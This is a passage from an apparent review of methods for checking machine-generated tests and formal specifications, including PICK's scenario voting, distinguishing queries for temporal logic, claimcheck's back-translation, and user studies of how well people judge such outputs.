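Tests should therefore come from the requirement, not the code. TiCoder's tests do, but they can still be wrong. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) reports a small pilot in which five models were asked to work out expected results for ten real bugs from written requirements alone. The best model agreed with the researchers' reference answers 89% of the time and the worst 66%. All five were perfect on a bug about time zones but struggled with one that involved counting digits.

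The model and the reviewer can also misread a requirement in the same way. For the rule "a professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 repeatedly wrote Alloy tests in which "colleagues" meant all other professors, when the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. Many students had made the same mistake, and a reviewer who shared it would approve the tests.

### Approving a plausible output

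Even a short test can be hard to judge. In one of TiCoder's tests, the correct output was the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0, which is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have approved a 3 if the tool had proposed it. Any such mistake would have made TiCoder drop the correct program.

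Tests of real software are even harder to judge. In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017), 54 graduate students each judged 15 generated tests of code from one of two open-source libraries. They could run and debug the code, and comments described what it should do. The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that contained a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two students judged all 15 correctly. Judging a test took about two minutes on average, and at that rate the 430 Alloy tests would take more than 14 hours.

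People may judge general conditions less accurately than test cases. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with generated postconditions. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

The biggest gap was for a function that returns the shared elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Of the programmers who saw the correct postcondition, 92% judged it correctly, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the incorrect postcondition rejects the correct result, 1, because it keeps the duplicate from the first list. A tool could run the postcondition on those lists and ask the reviewer whether 1 is the right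 result. Most people would probably find that much easier than judging the postcondition itself, although Kaufman and Murali did not test this.

Asking people about only such revealing cases should take less effort than having them approve every test. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of the field, recommends comparing how many interruptions each approach causes and how many wrong expected outputs it leaves.

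### Larger tasks

TiCoder finds revealing test cases by generating many programs, which Lahiri notes takes a lot of computation for long code or tasks with several functions. With 100 programs and 50 tests, TiCoder makes up to 5,000 test runs for one request. This is manageable for a ten-line function, but not for a feature that takes an agent an hour to write.

Generating fewer programs saves money but can hide an ambiguity. Suppose one program in 20 follows the interpretation the user wants. A set of 100 programs will almost certainly include at least one, but a set of five will include none 77% of the time (0.95^5). Those five programs would then agree with one another, so the user would never be asked about the ambiguity.

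Tests for larger tasks are also harder to judge. A test of a payment system may need a database, several accounts and a sequence of transactions before it produces any output to approve. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work when users cannot judge the tests.

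## Choosing among several candidate specifications by judging examples

TiCoder can distinguish two programs only if they happen to give different results on one of its tests. For some specification languages, a computer can calculate exactly which cases two specifications treat differently, then show a person one of those cases. Prasad and colleagues built PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout) on this principle. The user describes in ordinary language what they want, a language model writes several candidate specifications, and the user accepts or rejects concrete scenarios until at most one candidate is left.

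The form of a scenario depends on the language. For a regular expression, it is a string such as 25-12-2025. For temporal logic, it is a sequence of states, such as which coloured lights are on at each step. PICK also works for access-control policies, which state who may do what with which data, and there a scenario is a single request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment. Prasad and colleagues have released the regular-expression version of PICK as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, along with the anonymised data from their studies.

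### Where the candidates come from

PICK normally works with about four candidates. More candidates make it more likely that one is right, but can also mean more questions. The candidates can come from different language models, or from one model that answers the same request several times at a higher randomness setting. A program can also make them by mutation, for example by changing "one or more" in a pattern to "zero or more".

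Many mechanical mutations are mistakes that nobody would make. Prasad and colleagues therefore recommend adding candidates that match documented human misconceptions. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (2024) describes a way to build such variants for programming courses. The researchers collected student-written tests that a correct program failed, since such tests usually reflect a misunderstanding of the assignment. They grouped the tests by misunderstanding and wrote a faulty program for each group. These programs, which ordinary mutation tools do not produce, were much better at identifying students' misconceptions.

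The misconceptions about temporal logic come from surveys by Greenman and colleagues. When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out an "always". In one class of 57 students, 47 of 285 answers either left out an "always" or added one that didn't belong. Suppose the requirement is that whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. The correct formula is G(red → F blue), where G means "always". Without the G, the formula applies only if red is on at the first step. A run in which red comes on at the second step and blue never does violates the correct formula but satisfies the one without the G, and a person can reject that run without knowing any logic.

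A language model trained on formulas written by people may repeat their mistakes, and a reader with the same misconception would approve the generated formula. Someone who instead judges only an example run of the system does not have to interpret the formula.

### Computing the differences

L(A) is the set of all scenarios that candidate A accepts, and ¬L(B) is the set that candidate B rejects. Their intersection, L(A) ∩ ¬L(B), contains the scenarios that A accepts and B rejects. If A is a date pattern with the day first and B is one with the month first, this set contains 25-12-2025, and L(B) ∩ ¬L(A) contains 12-25-2025.

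PICK needs a language that is closed under negation and intersection. This means that for every specification in the language, another accepts exactly what the first rejects, and for any two specifications, another accepts exactly what both accept. The language can therefore express the difference between two specifications A and B, so a tool that can find examples for A can also find examples for the difference.

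With regular expressions, the computer turns each pattern into an automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and finishes in an accepting or a rejecting state. To compare two patterns, it negates one automaton by swapping its accepting and rejecting states, then intersects the result with the other automaton by running the two side by side. Any path to an accepting state of the combined machine gives a string that distinguishes the patterns. If no such path exists, whichever automaton is negated, the two patterns match the same strings. PICK then treats them as one candidate but keeps both versions, because the user may find one easier to read.

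Access-control policies can apply to any number of people and documents, so Prasad and colleagues added a limit on how many of each the computer considers. Such limits are common in policy analysis.

PICK shows two scenarios at a time. If candidates A and B each accept something that the other rejects, it shows one scenario that only A accepts and one that only B accepts. If B accepts everything that A accepts and more, it shows one scenario that both accept and one that only B accepts. With more candidates, it looks for scenarios that divide them into groups, but it stops searching after about a second, so its questions are not always the most informative. Prasad and colleagues doubt that perfect questions would help much when people's answers are imperfect.

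### The voting rule

Each judgement counts as a vote on every candidate:

- If the user accepts a scenario, every candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects a scenario, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote. The others get nothing.
- If the user answers "unsure", no votes change.

Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and a candidate needs at least one upvote to win. When the user rejects an example, candidates that also reject it earn no upvotes. Otherwise, a candidate could win just by excluding everything the user rejected, which even a pattern that matched nothing would do.

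In early trials, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the threshold to two downvotes cut the share of participants who did so by an average of 27%. The higher threshold helps because every wrong answer gives the right candidate a downvote. Someone who gets 5% of answers wrong has roughly a 51% chance of making at least one mistake in 14 judgements, but only a 15% chance of making two or more.

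The threshold has to be lower when candidates barely differ. For example, the pattern `a*` matches zero or more a's, while `a+` matches one or more. Only the empty string distinguishes them, so PICK reduces the threshold to one.

### A run with Unix file paths

Prasad and colleagues illustrate the process with a request for a pattern that matches Unix file paths. The model supplied four patterns, R1 to R4. The table shows each pattern's running total of upvotes and downvotes, in that order.

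| Round | Path | User's answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | Accept | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | `../a/` | Accept | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | `/a` | Accept | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| 2 | `//` | Reject | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |

R3 matches neither of the paths in round 1, so PICK eliminates it. PICK then finds two new paths that separate the other three patterns. The user accepts `/a`, which gives R2 its second downvote and eliminates it. The user rejects `//`, which only R1 matches, so R1 is eliminated and R4 wins. PICK keeps counting votes for R2 and R3 because the user can change an earlier answer, which may restore an eliminated pattern.

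The last answer is debatable because `//` is a legal path on Linux that leads to the root directory. If the user had accepted it, R1 and R4 would each have had three upvotes and one downvote, and the session would have continued. None of the four patterns matches both `../a/` and `//`, so a user who wanted both would need a fifth.

### When no candidate is left

A session can end with one candidate that has enough upvotes, or with none. It can also reach neither outcome, because the user gives contradictory answers that never fully eliminate or confirm any candidate.

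If no candidate remains at the end, the user may have clicked the wrong button. PICK lists all earlier answers together so that the user can spot and correct such a mistake. Alternatively, the model may never have written a correct candidate, or the user may not have decided what they want. Either of these last two problems would probably have gone unnoticed if the user had accepted the model's first answer.

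The user can then rewrite the request without starting again. PICK sends the earlier judgements to the language model with the new request and also applies them to the new candidates, so the votes will show whether any candidate contradicts a judgement.

### Results for patterns and policies

Prasad and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and required programming experience. For both regular expressions and access-control policies, they compared three groups of 50. One group saw only the list of candidates and could choose one, answer that none was right, or say they were unsure. The other two used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one with them hidden. In these studies, a candidate needed four upvotes to win.

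Participants counted as accurate if they ended with the right candidate. Only the dates had no right candidate, so there participants counted as accurate if they ended with none.

| Task | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
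| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did better than the list-only group on every task. The difference was statistically significant for both groups on the words, the dates and the accounting policy. It was also significant, though by small margins, for the group with the list hidden on the times and for the group with the list visible on the grading policy. Even with PICK, 16% to 42% of participants got each task wrong.

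The list-only group often overlooked edge cases. For the first task, words needed at least two letters and a b in every even position. Nineteen of the 50 chose a pattern that matches only words of even length, so it wrongly rejects "aba". On the dates task, 19 chose a pattern that allows 31 days in April, June, September and November but only 30 in January and the other long months. Even among the 13 people who said they regularly used regular expressions, nobody got both tasks right.

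Hiding the list made no significant difference to accuracy. Yet in each PICK group, 44 of 50 participants said seeing the list was or would be useful. As with the text format in the capture-the-flag experiment, people preferred something that did not make them more accurate. The released version lets users choose whether to see the list.

For each policy, a language model wrote a version that the researchers checked and used as the right answer. They then altered it to make three wrong versions. One permitted more requests, one permitted fewer, and one permitted some extra requests but refused others. Participants using PICK were two to four times as likely as the list-only group to eliminate all the policies, even though one was right. Prasad and colleagues consider this a safer way to fail, since people who chose from the list usually ended up with a policy that looked right but was subtly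 wrong. They had not planned this comparison and did not test it for significance.

The same tendency makes the dates result harder to interpret. Eliminating every candidate was correct in that case, so a participant who did so through careless answers also counted as accurate. The results for the words and the accounting policy are better evidence for PICK, because participants had to keep the right candidate as well as remove the wrong ones.

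### Results for temporal logic

For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues took three tasks from the earlier surveys of people who had studied the logic. They used those people's formulas as the candidates, instead of generating candidates with a language model. Fifty participants, who were not assumed to know temporal logic, used PICK with the formulas hidden. The researchers compared these participants' accuracy with that of the people surveyed earlier.

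Across the three tasks, PICK users found the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% in two earlier surveys. The advantage was clearest on a task where red had to be on in exactly one state. One wrong candidate for this task was F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that at some point red is on and then stays off forever. This formula also accepts a run in which red is on twice before staying off. Greenman and colleagues list this mistake in their catalogue of misconceptions, but PICK users only had to count the states with red on to reject the run.

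On the other two tasks, neither comparison showed a significant difference. Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than the trained people. Over the three tasks combined they were not, but some results for individual tasks were inconclusive.

The comparison favours PICK because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices chose among three, seven or nine candidates that always included the right one. With three candidates, a random choice would be right a third of the time. The study therefore shows that novices can often recognise the right behaviour once somebody has supplied the right formula, but not that they can match specialists without that help.

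Novices who succeeded made a median of 8 to 16 judgements, depending on the task. Including those who failed lowered the median for the seven-candidate task from 16 to 10, which suggests that many of the unsuccessful participants finished too soon.

None of the studies tested badly worded requests, which are common in practice and might produce worse candidates. Prasad and colleagues did not report how long participants took, because they could not tell who was multitasking. They also could not rule out that some participants had consulted a language model, although they showed the policies and runs as pictures to discourage copying.

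### Why PICK shows scenarios in pairs

Prasad and colleagues base the pairs on research into how people learn. Psychologists have found that most people understand an abstract idea better if they start from concrete examples. In 1955, Gibson and Gibson published evidence that people distinguish similar things more precisely when they see them side by side. Later work on "contrasting cases" suggests that examples should differ in a feature that matters and should include some that don't fit the idea.

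For example, someone who sees only 12-10-2025 may accept it without thinking about which number is the month. Seeing 25-12-2025 and 12-25-2025 side by side draws attention to the order of day and month. PICK can also highlight the characters that differ.

PICK fits this research imperfectly. It chooses pairs according to which candidates accept them, so the two scenarios may differ in several ways at once and leave the user unsure which difference matters. The studies also don't show how much the pairs contribute, because they compared PICK with a plain list rather than comparing pairs with single scenarios.

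PICK's users also judge examples instead of inventing them. Users of REGAE, an older tool for regular expressions, supply examples and request distinguishing strings themselves. Recognising a right answer is generally easier than producing one, and users need some understanding of two patterns to think of an example that separates them.

### When every candidate has the same fault

PICK looks for scenarios on which the candidates disagree, so it does not target cases that they all get wrong. The four date patterns from the study show how easily it could miss such a case.

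| Pattern | Dates it accepts |
|---|---|
| A | Any day up to 31 in any month, but only with a two-digit year |
| B | 30 days in every month except February, which has 28 |
| C | 31 days in April, June, September and November, 30 in the long months and 28 in February |
| D | Any digits in the right places |

The request was for valid dates in the form month/day/year, with a four-digit year, so 01/31/2025 should match, but A, B and C all reject it. If the model had written only those three, a careful user would eliminate A by accepting ordinary dates with four-digit years, and C by rejecting 04/31/2025 and 06/31/2025. PICK would then probably select B, which rejects the 31st of every month.

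Adding D helps less than one might expect. D accepts 01/31/2025 and B rejects it, so a tool could now show this date to distinguish them. But D accepts 10,000 combinations of month and day, and B accepts 358 of those. Only 7 of the remaining 9,642 are real dates in a non-leap year. A tool that picked from the 9,642 at random would nearly always show something like 47/83/2025. The user would reject it, which would probably eliminate D before 31 January came up.

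PICK has some protection against this. It prompts the language model to suggest interesting scenarios, which may well include month ends and leap years. Users can add scenarios or edit the ones they see. They can also continue after one candidate is left, judging further strings that it accepts and rejects. All of this depends on a person or a model supplying the missing case.

Another option is to keep several candidates instead of choosing one. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) arranges candidate translations of an ambiguous statement by logical strength, then searches for ones that bracket the intended reading. In the date example, B is stricter than the user wants and D is looser. Showing both would tell the user that the right pattern lies somewhere in between, which is more honest than presenting B as the answer. But a bracket also depends on the pool of candidates, and models do not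 always find the sensible readings. *Safe Autoformalization* cites a 2023 result in which people judged GPT-4's explanations of the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences correct only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for explanations written by people. Newer models may do better.

### Searching every short formula

A program can avoid depending on a model's candidates by generating all the formulas up to a certain size. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* does this for temporal logic on runs that end:

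1. The user labels a few runs, ten in most of the experiments, as acceptable or not.
2. The program generates every formula up to a size limit that agrees with these labels, and takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
3. It compares the guess with a rival formula, finds a run on which they disagree and has the user label it.
4. It removes every formula that conflicts with the label and repeats step 3 until no remaining formula differs from its guess.

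The user can also answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing and, if so, which event and when. In the delivery robot example, the user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The user answers that a delivery is missing after a pickup, so the program first searches formulas that require one. Later the program shows a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, and the user's rejection eliminates a formula that allowed the extra pickup. The program finds the right formula after 16 labels, compared with 20 without the answer in ordinary language.

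The experiments used 36 target formulas, with five runs for each, and the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas for the largest targets. When it compared its guess with every remaining rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target every time. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when runs could contain any sequence of events, and 12.5 in simulated environments such as a taxi service, where only some sequences are possible. PICK's users made about as many judgements for seven or nine candidates, partly because PICK requires repeated evidence and this method does not.

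Correct answers in ordinary language reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Incorrect answers did no harm if the program used them only to decide which candidate specifications to compare first. If it used them to narrow the search, its success rate in unrestricted runs fell from 100% to 74% or 58%, depending on the type of answer.

In the experiments, a program simulated the user and labelled every run correctly, and studies with human users and mistaken labels remain future work. A single wrong label permanently removes the right formula. A rule like PICK's two downvotes would make the method more robust but would require more labels. The guarantee also applies only if the right formula is within the size limit. The target's size was known to within one symbol in the experiments, but a user with a requirement in ordinary language would not know it that precisely.

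One experiment shows why the choice of runs matters. A faster version of the program compared its candidate formula with only three alternatives before stopping, and it often stopped at a wrong one. When the final formulas were checked on random runs in the simulated environments, 60 runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. A reviewer who correctly judged 60 such runs for each formula would still have approved nearly all the wrong ones.

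### Scenarios that are hard to judge

Every method in this section assumes that people can judge a scenario more reliably than a formula. PICK's scenarios are usually small even when the candidate specifications are large. A request has the same few parts whether the policy is ten lines long or a thousand, and runs of two or three states can distinguish between long temporal formulas. However, even a short scenario can still be difficult to judge.

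The variable-names task may be an example. Names had to start with a letter or an underscore, followed by any number of letters, digits or underscores. One wrong pattern differed from the right one only on names made entirely of underscores, so eliminating it meant accepting names like `_` and `__`. The instructions allowed these names, but they look like mistakes, which might be part of why PICK helped so little with this task.

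Sometimes the requirement itself is unclear. Greenman and colleagues intended "blue will turn on" to mean that blue is on now or later, but some people reasonably took it to mean a change from off to on. A run in which blue is on from the beginning distinguishes the two readings, but even a careful reviewer cannot tell which is right, so the person who made the request has to decide.

The way examples are presented matters too. Greenman and colleagues first wrote runs as rows of letters in brackets, a notation that confused 13 of 57 students, and used pictures in later surveys.

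The "unsure" button lets people skip a difficult scenario and return to it later, which is better than forcing a guess. But if two candidates differ only on difficult scenarios, a person who skips all of those scenarios hasn't chosen between the candidates.

Database queries are a harder case, and Prasad and colleagues explain why PICK does not support them. No general procedure can decide whether one query's results always include another's, so a tool that finds no difference between two queries can't always rule one out. A query also has no meaning without a database, so the reviewer has to judge a table of results against other tables.

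APEL shows that people can choose among candidate database queries by judging example results, if the databases are small enough. Suppose somebody asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query returns every first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. Zhong and colleagues expose the fault with a tiny database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice", but it is easy to see that neither Alice has both. Across 240 requests, APEL found the right query 75% of the time using answers from 11 students who were not programmers. That matched the database experts who had originally labelled the requests, while the language model's first choice was right only 59% of the time.

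The same regular expression can mean different things in different programming tools, so a user could judge every string correctly, get a pattern that is right in PICK and then paste it into a program that interprets it differently. Prasad and colleagues suggest running each candidate in several tools and asking about strings on which they disagree, but have not built this.

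## Translating the specification back into plain language

People who judge scenarios check a specification one case at a time. A back-translation instead describes in ordinary language everything the specification guarantees. People who cannot read the formula can then compare the description with what they asked for, but this only helps if the description is accurate.

Language models write such descriptions easily, but often with the requirement in their context. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, for example, each model wrote a formula and explained in the same answer which phrase of the requirement matched which part of the formula. A model that has just read "sort a list" may describe a specification of sorting even if the formula only requires increasing order. Users would then be comparing their request with a restatement of it. A translator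 that has never seen the requirement is much less able to repeat it.

### One contract, step by step

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a tool of that name which separates translating from judging. One of their examples has the requirement to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The Dafny contract has two conditions:

```
requires a.Length > 0
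ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The `requires` line restricts the contract to non-empty arrays. The `ensures` line makes `c` equal to a slice of `a`. Positions start at 0, and a Dafny slice leaves out the position after the two dots. If `a` is 4, 5, 6, the slice covers positions 0 and 1, so `c` must be 4, 5, but the user wanted 5, 6. A program that drops the last element instead of the first satisfies this contract, and Dafny will prove it correct.

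The tool makes two calls to language models:

1. The translator receives the contract without the requirement. It writes that `c` contains the elements of `a` from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, and adds that this means all elements except the last.
2. The judge receives the requirement and the back-translation without the contract. It disputes the match, because the requirement removes the first element and the back-translation describes removing the last.

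The contract includes the method's name, `remove_front`, which gives the translator a hint about the request. In this run, the translator still described the slice correctly.

### The test on 3,234 pairs

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal specification. The 362 Dafny pairs come from 62 textbook programs. The others are mathematics competition problems stated in Lean (1,296 pairs) and in two similar proof languages, Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

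Mutation produced the faulty pairs. For the requirement "Swap two integers", one faulty contract covers only the case where the first integer is zero. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still pass verification.

If every faulty pair in a test built this way shows signs of editing and every faithful one is untouched, a judge can score well by detecting edits without understanding the specification. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 pairs, almost a third of the total, with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as a double negation or two conditions joined by "and". In Dafny and Lean, a prover confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. In Isabelle and Rocq, the rewrites follow general laws of logic.

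The table shows average recall, which is the mean of the share of faithful pairs the judge accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. A judge that accepted every pair would score 50%. The translator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, given the requirement and the formal text | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
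| The same call, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical faults | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, with the judge also given the formal text | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The tool beat the plain single call by 8.2 to 9.8 points. Part of this advantage came from the list, which the tool's judge also receives. The tool beat a single call with the same list by 4.2 to 6.0 points.

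An earlier comparison instead favored a direct judge over back-translation. Amster and colleagues cite Mathesis, a 2025 system for Lean, where the judge scored 0.85 and back-translation 0.65 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. That test used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, and specifications written by a model rather than ones damaged on purpose.

### What each part contributes

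To find out where the advantage came from, Amster and colleagues changed one part of the tool at a time.

Giving the translator the requirement lowered average recall by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The tool's detection rate for faulty pairs fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while its acceptance rate for faithful pairs held steady or rose. We would expect this pattern if the translator was repeating the requirement, and it is the best evidence for withholding the requirement from the translator.

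Skipping the translation lowered the results by 2.8 to 6.0 points in the version whose judge also sees the formal text. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the list changed the results by less than a point, so the tool's performance was not simply due to the list containing the test answers.

Showing the judge the formal text as well as the back-translation lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, the share of faithful pairs it accepted fell by 9.9 to 12.0 points. A likely reason is that the translator was told to leave out structure that carries no meaning, such as double negations, and a judge that sees this structure in the formal text may take it for a discrepancy. The averages also imply that the judge caught slightly more of the faults in those three languages when it had the formal text, so the formal text made it more likely to reject both faithful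 and faulty pairs.

The benefit also depends on how well the judge reads formal languages. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 54.7% on Lean in a single call and 82.2% with the tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the test, scored between 91.4% and 94.8% in a single call, and its score with the tool was within a percentage point of its score with the list alone. A judge that already understands the formula gains little from a translation. Amster and colleagues ran this comparison only on the version that shows the judge the formal text, so the fully separated version might still help a strong judge a little.

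### More missed faults in Lean

In Lean, claimcheck had a higher average than the single call with the list, but it caught fewer of the faulty pairs (88.4% instead of 95.9%). Its average was higher because it accepted about 87% of the faithful pairs instead of about 70% (calculated from the averages).

Suppose a team has 1,000 Lean specifications, 100 of them faulty, and a person reviews only the ones that the tool flags. At these rates, the single call would flag about 360 specifications and miss 4 faulty ones, while claimcheck would flag about 200 and miss 12. Whether claimcheck is an improvement depends on whether avoiding about 160 reviews is worth missing 8 more faulty specifications.

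The kinds of fault may explain the difference between languages. Just over half of the faulty Lean statements have a changed number or a slightly stricter or looser inequality, which an English summary can easily obscure. In contrast, 92% of the faulty statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq are the original with "not" in front, which is hard to miss. Some of the faults missed in Lean may not be real faults, since Amster and colleagues did not prove that every changed number or inequality altered the meaning. They also warn that all the specifications were short enough to take in at once.

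### What happens when people do the comparing

The judge in all these tests was a language model, so the results do not show that people catch more faults with back-translations. The study did not test whether untrained readers, who also can't read the formal text, would benefit as much as the weak models did. The capture-the-flag experiment, in which an English version was no better than raw formulas, is a reason not to assume they would.

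Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, showed back-translations to people. Their system translates a requirement into signal temporal logic, and a blind translator turns the formula back into English. The user accepts the English version or types a correction, for up to ten rounds. Participants supplied 40 requirements and tried each with seven language models, for a total of 280 sessions.

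They accepted a specification in 202 sessions (72.1%) and wrote 730 corrections. With the four strongest models, they accepted one in 154 of 160 sessions and wrote 102 corrections, or about two for every three sessions. With the weakest model, they accepted one in 3 of 40 sessions and wrote 297 corrections. The review therefore takes much less work when the model writing the formulas is good.

These figures measure agreement, not correctness. Experts confirmed 629 of 634 specifications, but an automated judge, not the participants, had accepted those. No comparison group read the formulas. In a separate simulation, Ye and Yin made the judge wrongly approve 10% of the time. With one mid-sized model, the share of correct specifications fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, although the system reported success in 92.0% of cases. A reviewer with affirmation bias could have the same effect.

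Better-controlled experiments with people come from research on translation between human languages, where someone sends a message in a language they can't read and checks it by having a machine translate it back.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on. Those who received back-translations made significantly better decisions than they had without them, and were right 71.6% of the time. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, but kept a wrong answer in 21%. They also recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones.

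In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 doctors to judge Chinese translations of hospital discharge instructions. Some saw back-translations, and the others an automatic quality rating. Back-translations did not significantly improve the doctors' overall score, which took their confidence into account, but they helped doctors detect dangerous errors better than the rating did. For a mistranslated sentence about draining a patient's knee, 91% of doctors with the back-translation made the right decision, compared with 37% of those with the rating.

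A back-translation can also reassure people without improving the result. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 people wrote messages for translation into Czech or Estonian. With a back-translation as the only aid, their confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.59 across all versions of the experiment. The quality of the final translations did not rise significantly.

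These experiments may underestimate how well people could check formal specifications, because a formula, unlike a Spanish sentence, has an exact meaning. But most people have more practice at spotting a strange sentence about a knee than at noticing that "at some point" should have been "at all times".

### Translating by fixed rules

A program can also translate a specification back by fixed rules, without a language model. The same specification then always produces the same text, and engineers can check the rules once instead of checking every translation.

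In *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, Guta and Kusper (2025) tried this on a web shop with 32 functional requirements and 15 others. A language model turned the requirements into diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. The tool then used fixed rules to describe the diagrams in English and displayed each description next to the original requirement.

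The descriptions were often accurate but of little use. For the requirement "Add item to cart with quantity", the tool produced a paragraph about an item's ten data fields, naming six and adding "and 4 more". For "Validate stock on each cart update", it listed the fields of a cart and mentioned an operation called `validateStock`, which shows that the operation exists but not that the shop runs it on each update. The tool gave exactly the same description for the requirement to recalculate totals.

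Guta and Kusper concluded that mechanical translation is not sufficient, even when the text is well written. People state requirements as what they want to do, while the rules describe how the model is built, so a reader has to work out how the two relate. Guta and Kusper did not measure how long this takes or how many errors people find, and they do not consider the tool ready for practical use yet.

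### Structured English

Another way to keep the English reliable is to use a structured natural language, which allows only certain sentence patterns, each corresponding to one formula. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use such languages in ARTEMIS. A language model rewrites the requirement as a structured sentence, and a fixed procedure turns that sentence into temporal logic.

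In the main example, an autopilot must pull an aircraft up when it exceeds certain limits, provided the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. One structured version is "while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup", where "!" means "not". The model was given the requirement, which may still bias it toward an expected sentence. But the sentence determines the formula, so the model cannot describe one specification and deliver another.

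Readers can still misunderstand the sentence. "Upon limit" applies when the limit is first exceeded and "whenever limit" applies every time it is exceeded, but many people would use the two interchangeably in everyday English. ARTEMIS therefore asks the user to confirm that the model has divided the requirement into parts without losing anything, then to accept or reject short runs of the system for each part. Nine candidates for the timing of the pull-up differ in ways that are hard to put into words, but three runs are enough to choose among them.

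Mendoza and colleagues measured the reviewer's effort by the number of runs they had to inspect. With ARTEMIS, no requirement needed more than 11 runs, compared with up to 93 for LTLTalk, an older tool that compares candidates two at a time. On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer runs, or 2.52 times fewer when there were more than ten candidates. Its runs were also simpler, averaging 3.3 variables each.

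In these runs, a program answered in place of a person, following an expert's formula, so the answers were free of human error and fatigue. Mendoza and colleagues also added expert formulas to the candidates so that a correct one was always available. When the model had to produce a correct formula itself, it failed for 14% of the requirements even after 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues assumed that checking the parts took negligible effort, but they did not time it.

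### Ambiguity in the English

One objection to back-translation is that it restores the ambiguity that formalization removed. The `remove_front` example comes close to this. Since `a.Length - 1` is the index of the last element, a reader could easily take "from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`" to mean the whole array. The fault is visible only because the translator added that this range leaves out the last element.

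*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example in which the ambiguity hid a fault. The requirement was that after a program inserts an element at a valid position in a list, the list has that element at that position. One candidate compared the two elements in a way that crashes if the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no value". The back-translation used only the word "equals" for this comparison, and a model that checked it against the requirement gave it a perfect score, the same as the correct candidate. The model's check did expose a fault in another candidate, which required the position to be less than the length of the list and so excluded insertion at the end.

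Liu and colleagues respond by adding a concrete case. Their tool, Monty, looks for an input on which the two leading candidates differ, here a null element, and asks the user which behaviour is right. In their experiments, a program answered in place of users.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) starts from the problem that no procedure can decide whether two English texts agree. Its method translates the English back-translation into formal language again and uses a solver to compare the two formal versions. This can reveal that the English has lost or changed something. But it would probably not catch the fault in `remove_front`, because an accurate description of removing the last element would translate back into the same faulty contract, so somebody still has to compare the English with the requirement.

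The translator could also spell everything out, but very explicit English becomes long and can be as hard to follow as the formula.

### Fluent sentences that hide an error

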